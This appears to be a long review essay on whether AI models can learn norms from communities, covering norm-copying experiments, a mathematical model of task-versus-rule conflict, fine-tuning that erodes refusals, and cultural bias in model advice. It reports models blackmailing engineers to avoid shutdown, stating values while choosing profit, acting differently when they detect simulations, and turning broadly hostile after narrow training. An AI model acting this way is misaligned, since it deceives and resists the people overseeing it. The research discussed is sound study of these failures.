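Newcomers that could only look back at their last ten discussions hardly ever followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude. Adding a separate step to edit each message before sending it helped a good deal. In the simplest version, a model edited the message to make it consistent with earlier conversations, and the resulting messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. When a model first put the norm into words, the messages followed it between 6 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Newcomers could add a symbol fairly easily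 but struggled to use a word an exact number of times.

This comparison was slightly unfair to memory. The newcomer had instructions to restore the conversation if others avoided it, but none about hidden norms. The editing steps came with instructions to match the group or look for its rule. Some of their advantage may come from that hint, which a person joining a strange group would hardly need.

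More worryingly, when the other agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the agents that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. One concluded that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star and the words "side" and "velmish", when only the lightning bolt mattered. The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by using quirks such as opening with a sonnet and by limiting each message to 200 words. The agents kept copying, and their answers and norm-following got much worse. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside.

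Memory works better when it stores lessons instead of transcripts. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had six small models talk with characters from five countries, who would grant a request only if the model respected local norms. After each conversation, the model received a score of −1, 0 or 1 for its manners and wrote down what it had learned, for example to take a business card with both hands. All six models improved, and the best rose from an average of 0.13 to 0.34. In a small test with reversed norms, such as deferring to children instead of elders, the same model rose from −0.42 to −0.03. The models could learn unfamiliar manners from explicit scores, though not yet very well.

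Ethics is different from good manners. By about age four, children will usually say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but that a teacher may change the rule about where to hang coats. A machine that learned only what a group punishes would have no basis for this distinction, and it would conform to a cruel group as easily as to a kind one.

### What a child brings to its upbringing

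Aristotle thought that nature gives people the capacity for virtue, but that they become virtuous through habit. Many eighteen-month-olds will hand back something a stranger has dropped, without any reward. Children also love their carers and hate being left out, which is much of the reason other people's disapproval affects them. A language model may have no comparable feelings or inclinations. In *Reading the Room*, silence mattered to the newcomer largely because its instructions were to keep the discussion going.

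The ape Kanzi gives this objection some support. A human upbringing did not give him a human mind, so it may not give a machine a human conscience. But evolution also gave people spite and jealousy, which an upbringing has to work against and a machine need not share. Developers can also partly choose a machine's starting dispositions, as the results of Tice and colleagues suggest. The objection is a good reason not to expect the same methods to produce the same character, but it doesn't show that no upbringing could work.

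### Knowing a norm and caring about it

A machine might also learn every norm of a community and be indifferent to all of them. Aristotle noticed something similar in students, who can string together the phrases of a subject they do not yet know. He said the knowledge has to become part of them, which takes time.

The ship experiment shows that a model can recall and endorse rules without reliably following them. In another version, Baines and colleagues had a model read about the charter and then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 2 per cent of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Yet in conversation it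 recalled the rules as well as the first model did and endorsed them about as often. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

The result shows that what a model says about its values is poor evidence of what it will do. One could say in the model's defence that its trainers had occasionally shown it that they preferred profit, and an employee might draw the same conclusion. A better test is whether a model keeps to a norm when doing so requires a sacrifice. As the researchers increased the sacrifice needed to follow the charter, the first model kept following it and the second stopped. Developers can measure this behaviour, though nobody knows whether a machine can care about anything in the sense of having feelings about it.

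### Strong before it is good

Human communities can let children learn from their mistakes because children are weak. A toddler who bites does little damage, and an adult can carry it out of the room. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, before anybody has corrected its conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

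Learning from a community's reactions makes this harder, because the learner has to break norms to discover them. Quixote's agent could try robbing a pharmacy in its practice runs, and the newcomer in *Reading the Room* had to annoy its companions by leaving out smiley faces. Neither did any harm, because the pharmacy was imaginary and the missing smiley faces were trivial. Developers can likewise let a powerful model misbehave in simulations, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it.

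Aydin and colleagues would avoid the problem by never letting skills get ahead of values. The finding that values can be instilled during the last tenth of pretraining is convenient, but a developer who relies on it will have to contain a capable model with unreliable values for most of its training. Parents give children more freedom as the children show they can handle it, and developers can expand a model's access to money, code and the internet in the same way. Developers have less time to watch, though, because a child takes years to become dangerous and a model may be dangerous the first time anyone talks to it.

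## Do norms learned from a community last, and whose should they be?

People who learn good habits at home sometimes lose them in a job that rewards other habits. The same could happen to a language model if a developer trains it to follow rules of conduct and later trains it on tasks where an automatic check rewards only finished work. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan and colleagues use a mathematical model of evolution to work out what an agent learns in each setting and how long the learning lasts.

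The agent has to choose between finishing a task and following a rule that gets in the way. For example, someone might ask an assistant to send a document that a rule requires it to withhold. Many copies of the agent face the same choice at once, and the environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that chose the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others disappear.

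### Why the copies should not all do the same thing

Suppose the environment rewards every copy that chooses the task in 80 per cent of generations, and every copy that chooses the rule in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if all the copies do this, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule.

Let *p* be the share of copies that choose the task, and let each successful copy produce *m* new ones. The population grows by a factor of *mp* when the environment rewards the task and *m*(1 − *p*) when it rewards the rule. Taking logarithms turns this repeated multiplication into addition, so the average growth per generation is

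growth = log m + 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)

The first term is constant, and the slope of the rest is 0.8/*p* − 0.2/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0.8. Growth is lower on either side of that point, so the population grows fastest when its copies choose the task exactly as often as the environment rewards it. Each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The difference builds up quickly. Suppose 1,000 copies go through ten generations, eight that reward the task and two that reward the rule, and each successful copy produces two more:

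| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | 6,872 |
| 90% | 74% | 4,408 |
| 99% | 79% | 94 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

This works like spreading savings over several investments, but only if the copies share the same risk. If each copy got its verdict from a different customer, the losses would average out and always choosing the task would be best. Copies of a real model share some risks, since a regulator can order them all withdrawn at once, but most everyday verdicts come from separate users.

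The result is also an odd guide to good conduct. If people approve of sending the document four times out of five, finding out which kind of case this is would be better than withholding the document at random one time in five, but the agents in the model can't ask. When people never reward the task, though, the best share of times to do it is zero, so following the result would not mean breaking a rule that everyone always upholds.

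### Three ways of settling the conflict

In one of the three policies that Brennan and colleagues compare, a task-only agent always finishes the task. This policy is ideal in a "sandbox", their term for a training environment that rewards only finishing the task, but it fails among people who sometimes reward following the rule.

An agent with fixed weights scores the task and the rule by how much is at stake, and is more likely to choose the action with the higher score. If it gives the task any weight at all, a sufficiently urgent request will almost always make it hand over the document, even if people would never approve. The designer can prevent this by giving the task no weight, but then the agent is too reluctant to do things that people usually want.

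The third agent learns from experience. It counts how often people have rewarded the task in each kind of situation and chooses the task about that often. It ignores the task's value, so a bigger prize doesn't make it choose the task more often.

In a simulation with 144 kinds of situation, 60 of which never rewarded the task, the task-only population lasted 1.6 generations on average. With the best possible fixed weights, a population lost about 7 per cent of its potential size each generation. After 20,000 generations, the learning agent was losing only about half a per cent. It needed about nine encounters with each kind of situation to overtake the fixed weights, and in a new situation it guessed. Brennan and colleagues note that they tested only one simple formula for the weights. A reward model trained on people's judgments can represent much subtler trade-offs.

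### How later training wears conduct down

The learning agent can also unlearn. If it begins with no preference, its chance of choosing the task is

(1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + times the situation came up)

Suppose the agent has met requests for the secret document ten times, and each time people rewarded it for refusing. Its chance of sending the document is now 1/12, or about 8 per cent. A developer then moves it to a sandbox that rewards sending the document every time. The last column of this table assumes that somebody checks one copy's decision on each occasion:

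| Sandbox lessons so far | Chance of breaking the rule next time | Chance that a check has already found a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 27% | 39% |
| 4 | 31% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% |

The agent had ten lessons from people, and it takes ten sandbox lessons before it is as likely to break the rule as to keep it. But it has probably already broken the rule by the fourth sandbox lesson, because each occasion carries a small chance of a violation, and that chance grows each time.

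More lessons from people delay the full reversal much more than they delay the first violation. After 1,000 lessons in refusing, the full reversal takes 1,000 sandbox lessons, but a first violation becomes likely after only 37. The number of sandbox lessons needed for a full reversal grows in proportion to the agent's experience with people, while the number needed to make a first violation likely grows only with the square root of that experience. If many copies are checked at once, the first violation appears even sooner.

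All this assumes an agent that never forgets. If each new lesson moves the agent a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict, seven sandbox lessons are enough to reverse any amount of earlier experience. Such an agent needs to keep going back to people, but forgetting also lets it follow norms that change.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same simulated world. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, and others learned by reinforcement. After each new lesson, some networks practised on all their past experience, while others used only the latest lesson.

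Memory made the biggest difference. The networks had about 139 lessons from people in each kind of situation before they went into the sandbox. Predicting networks that used only the latest lesson broke the strictest rules more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four sandbox lessons per situation. Those that kept practising on their whole history broke them 12 per cent of the time, even after 21 lessons.

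Reinforcement-learning networks that practised on their whole history never broke the strict rules in the sandbox. But in a test before the sandbox, they broke the rules 69 per cent of the time when given a task worth twice as much as any they had met. So a network can keep following rules in familiar situations and still break them for a larger reward. These networks took only two numbers as input and had two possible actions, so they are weak evidence about language models.

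### Rules that an agent should not have to learn

An agent that learns from counts never completely stops breaking a rule. When people never reward the task, it still breaks the rule an average of 4.5 times over 139 encounters, which is far too often if a single violation can end the project. A fixed prohibition reduces violations to zero, and later training cannot weaken it.

The designer may be wrong, which is dangerous. If people want the document sent one time in twenty, a population in the model that always refuses dies out after an average of 20 encounters. A very strong initial leaning towards refusal is almost as dangerous for a group of 100 copies, even if experience could in principle overcome it, because all of them will probably refuse when people want the document.

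Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should fix a rule when breaking it would be very harmful and they are confident it is right, and let agents learn the rest. This is sensible, but their model penalizes mistaken prohibitions too heavily. An AI system that wrongly refuses one request usually annoys a customer and stays in use. In an appendix, the researchers let agents that refuse a rewarded task keep some of their copies, and always refusing can then be best even if people occasionally reward the task.

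They acknowledge other limits. Their agents can't ask for clarification or hand a decision to a person, as a real assistant often should. The agents always recognise which situation they are in and never deceive whoever rewards them. Most importantly, the model treats whatever people reward as the target, so a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one can teach good conduct.

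### What later training does to real language models

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment in which a language model would learn first from people and then in a sandbox, or in the reverse order. They have not yet run it, but other researchers have given well-behaved models narrow extra training and then tested their behavior in a wider range of situations.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. They asked it selected questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

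In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. The code was the same, but training on these examples did not have the same effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intentions the examples imply. Secretly giving someone dangerous code is what a malicious person would do, and the model may have learned to act like one.

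The counting agent can't represent either result. It treats each situation separately, so lessons about code would change only how it writes code. It also records which action earned a reward, but not what the action suggests about character. Real models generalise much more, which makes bad lessons more dangerous and might also make good ones more powerful.

A possible explanation is that the character was already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that the model had before the narrow training. Training on each of four unrelated kinds of bad example made use of this same pattern. When the researchers blocked it during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had no bad training, the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the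 time.

But the causes are still in dispute. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on thirteen sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so one bad character may not explain every case. They trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

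Training on harmless material can also make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight models by retraining them only on harmless material. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers began to list the steps, but a version given the same amount of training on school mathematics still refused.

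Cao and colleagues also tested whether the retrained models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to read this distinction from each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. At the end of the request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. Just before the retrained models began to answer, however, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones than they had in the original models. So the models could still recognise harmful requests, but the training had weakened the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Similarly, one model in the trading-ship experiment could recite its charter and still choose profit.

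Refusals also weakened early in training. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step and that ended with weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points, including 9 in the first eighth of training. This fits the prediction that violations come well before a full reversal, but it doesn't show that the models learn by anything like counting.

The closest match to the sandbox is *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), in which Hahm, Min and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of agents successfully using websites or writing code. Afterwards, all five models carried out more harmful tasks. A small version of Llama 3.1 completed 62 per cent of harmful web tasks, up from 24 per cent. Some of that rise reflects skill, because the model also became much better at harmless web tasks. But its refusal rate also fell, from 32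 per cent to 8 per cent, which skill does not explain. Refusals fell in most of the tests, but not all.

Most models in these experiments are small or a couple of years old, and the extra training contained no reminders about safety. Brennan and colleagues' results with networks suggest that mixing old lessons about conduct into later training would help.

### Choosing the authorities

Even if developers could make learned norms last, they would still have to decide whose norms a model should learn. That choice affects both how the model behaves and what it presents as true, and switching a model from one community's norms to another's can be surprisingly easy.

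Collins and colleagues showed this with two customised versions of ChatGPT. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative science, and told it to treat them as authoritative. One set of papers was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject. The researchers did not change the model's weights.

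Ordinary ChatGPT and the customised fringe version both answered in fluent, professional prose. Physicists do not know whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, but the fringe version confidently said yes and described ten such explanations. Two experts each gave that answer 1 out of 10. On the gravitational wave questions, the fringe version's marks ranged from 0 to 2, far below ordinary ChatGPT's. The team members who were not physicists could not have told the difference without help.

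The experts who gave the marks had also chosen the papers and written the questions, so the marks are less independent than they look. The result is also little evidence of the model's own judgment, because the model was following instructions, and a ghostwriter given the same ones might have produced something similar. The greater worry is for readers, because someone who uses such a chatbot without knowing how it was set up can't easily find out which community shaped its answers.

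### Which cultures do models reflect?

Ordinary language models match some countries' values better than others, although nobody told them to favour any particular country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Tao and colleagues that the values of five GPT models most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a comparison in which models' default answers reflected Western European values. Asking the models to take a particular culture into account improved the match for over 70 per cent of countries.

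Newer models still lean the same way when they give advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The users came from ten countries. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1, for putting family and community first, to 5, for putting the individual first. Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with how people in the same countries answered the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs.

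On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. Another possible explanation is that the advice varies less between countries than people's values do, which would make it too individualist in some countries and not individualist enough in others. The models were not individualist on every topic, and when users asked whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

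The exact size of these gaps is doubtful. Survey respondents say how they feel about divorce in general, while the user in the dilemma asks what to do about her own unhappy marriage. Someone who thinks divorce is usually wrong might still advise a friend to leave, so putting both kinds of answer on one scale takes a good deal of judgment.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, avoided this problem by giving four models 101 questions taken from the survey itself. Asking in the local language hardly brought the answers closer to local people's, and it made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking the model to predict how a person from that country would answer worked best for three of the models. For GPT-5.4, this reduced the average gap from 0.34 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match.

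So the models have learned more about other countries' values than their ordinary answers show, though most of the gap remains even when they predict those values. *The Culture Within* (2026) supports this with evidence from models' internal representations. Among 43 countries, those that a model represented as similar also tended to have similar answers in the World Values Survey. A model can apparently learn a good deal about a community's norms without adopting them, as an anthropologist does.

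The effect of language is less predictable on political topics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the position a model treats as neutral changes with the language of the question, but not in a consistent direction. The neutral positions in two languages may be far apart on one topic and close together on another, or even swap places. A developer therefore can't correct for language with one fixed adjustment.

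### Can a learner criticise its teachers?

Matching a community's values more closely is an improvement only if those values are good, and a learner that just does what its community rewards cannot tell whether they are. People also get their first moral ideas from the communities that raise them, so it is not obvious how they can judge those communities' values any better.

Moral relativists think actions are right or wrong only by the standards of some community, much as "colour" is the correct spelling in Britain and a mistake in the United States. A critic can still point out that a community breaks its own rules, as abolitionists did when they quoted slaveholders' words about liberty, or condemn it by another community's standards. But on the relativists' view she can't say that its deepest standards are simply mistaken, because there are no standards beyond those of communities to judge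 them by.

Many people find this hard to accept, since it implies that slavery in a society with no ideal of liberty would have been beyond that kind of criticism. The relativist can reply that we are free to condemn such a society by our own standards, and that it is unclear what more we could want. Relativism also does not necessarily lead to tolerance, because a community whose standards require it to convert its neighbours by force acts rightly by those standards when it does so.

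McDowell gives learners more room to revise what they were taught. He holds that an upbringing leaves people with a "standing obligation" to reflect on what they have learned, and he compares them to sailors repairing their ship at sea, who can't take the whole ship apart while they are sailing in it. But *Unbounded Naturalism*, an essay on *Mind and World*, quotes passages in which he insists that the repairs can be radical. People may have to throw out parts of what they inherited and form new concepts, though they still use materials that their tradition gave them.

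The essay objects that this is too conservative. A tradition can tolerate, and even encourage, some dissent without changing in any important way. Really new criticism may begin when someone realises that the usual way of applying a concept has been unjust to somebody. Such criticism may make no sense by the tradition's existing standards. If every new thought has to meet those standards, the most important criticisms will look like nonsense.

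The term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s. Women had experienced harassment for much longer, but many employers saw only flirting and would have been puzzled by a complaint. McDowell could point out that the women built the concept from old words and familiar ideas about fair treatment at work. The objector could answer that by the standards of the time there was nothing to complain about.

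I think McDowell has the better of this exchange, because a thought can start from a tradition without needing the tradition's immediate approval. But the objection is strong against a learner trained only by approval. If raters find a new moral idea absurd, training makes the model less likely to express it again, whereas the women who coined the term could keep talking to one another until other people understood. A language model does have one advantage over the counting agent, because it was also trained on the writings of reformers, including many whose neighbours thought they were talking nonsense.

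### One model for many communities

A relativist would naturally have an AI follow the norms of the user's community, but it can be hard to tell which community that is. A young woman in Lagos who asks about an arranged marriage may belong to a church, a university and a family that disagree about it, and a survey of average Nigerian opinion does not settle which of them should guide the advice. The policy also cannot extend to facts. The contributors to viXra are a community too, but their views do not affect whether a detector has picked up a gravitational wave.

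McDowell's view suggests that a model should help people to reason within their own traditions. It could show the woman the reasons her religion and her family's customs give for refusing as well as for accepting. To do this, the model would need to know much more about a tradition than its average survey answers. It would also need to know the arguments within the tradition, and models have been trained on many of these. The people who belong to the tradition would still decide which parts of it to replace.

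The objector would want the model to be able to say things that nobody in the user's community has yet thought to say. That is valuable, but it is riskier from a model than from a person. A human reformer has to persuade neighbours who know her and can argue back. One model can make the same suggestion to millions of people, and a company in another country may have shaped its views. The individualist lean in models' advice could be useful moral criticism or an accident of the training text, and we can't tell which by measuring its size.

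The test for fixed prohibitions helps with part of this problem. Helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and hardly any community approves of it, so a developer can reasonably forbid it everywhere. Greetings and table manners can vary from place to place without much harm. Arranged marriage falls between the two, because a mistake can ruin a life and communities disagree about what the mistake would be. On such questions, a model can at least tell the user that people disagree and whose view it is giving.
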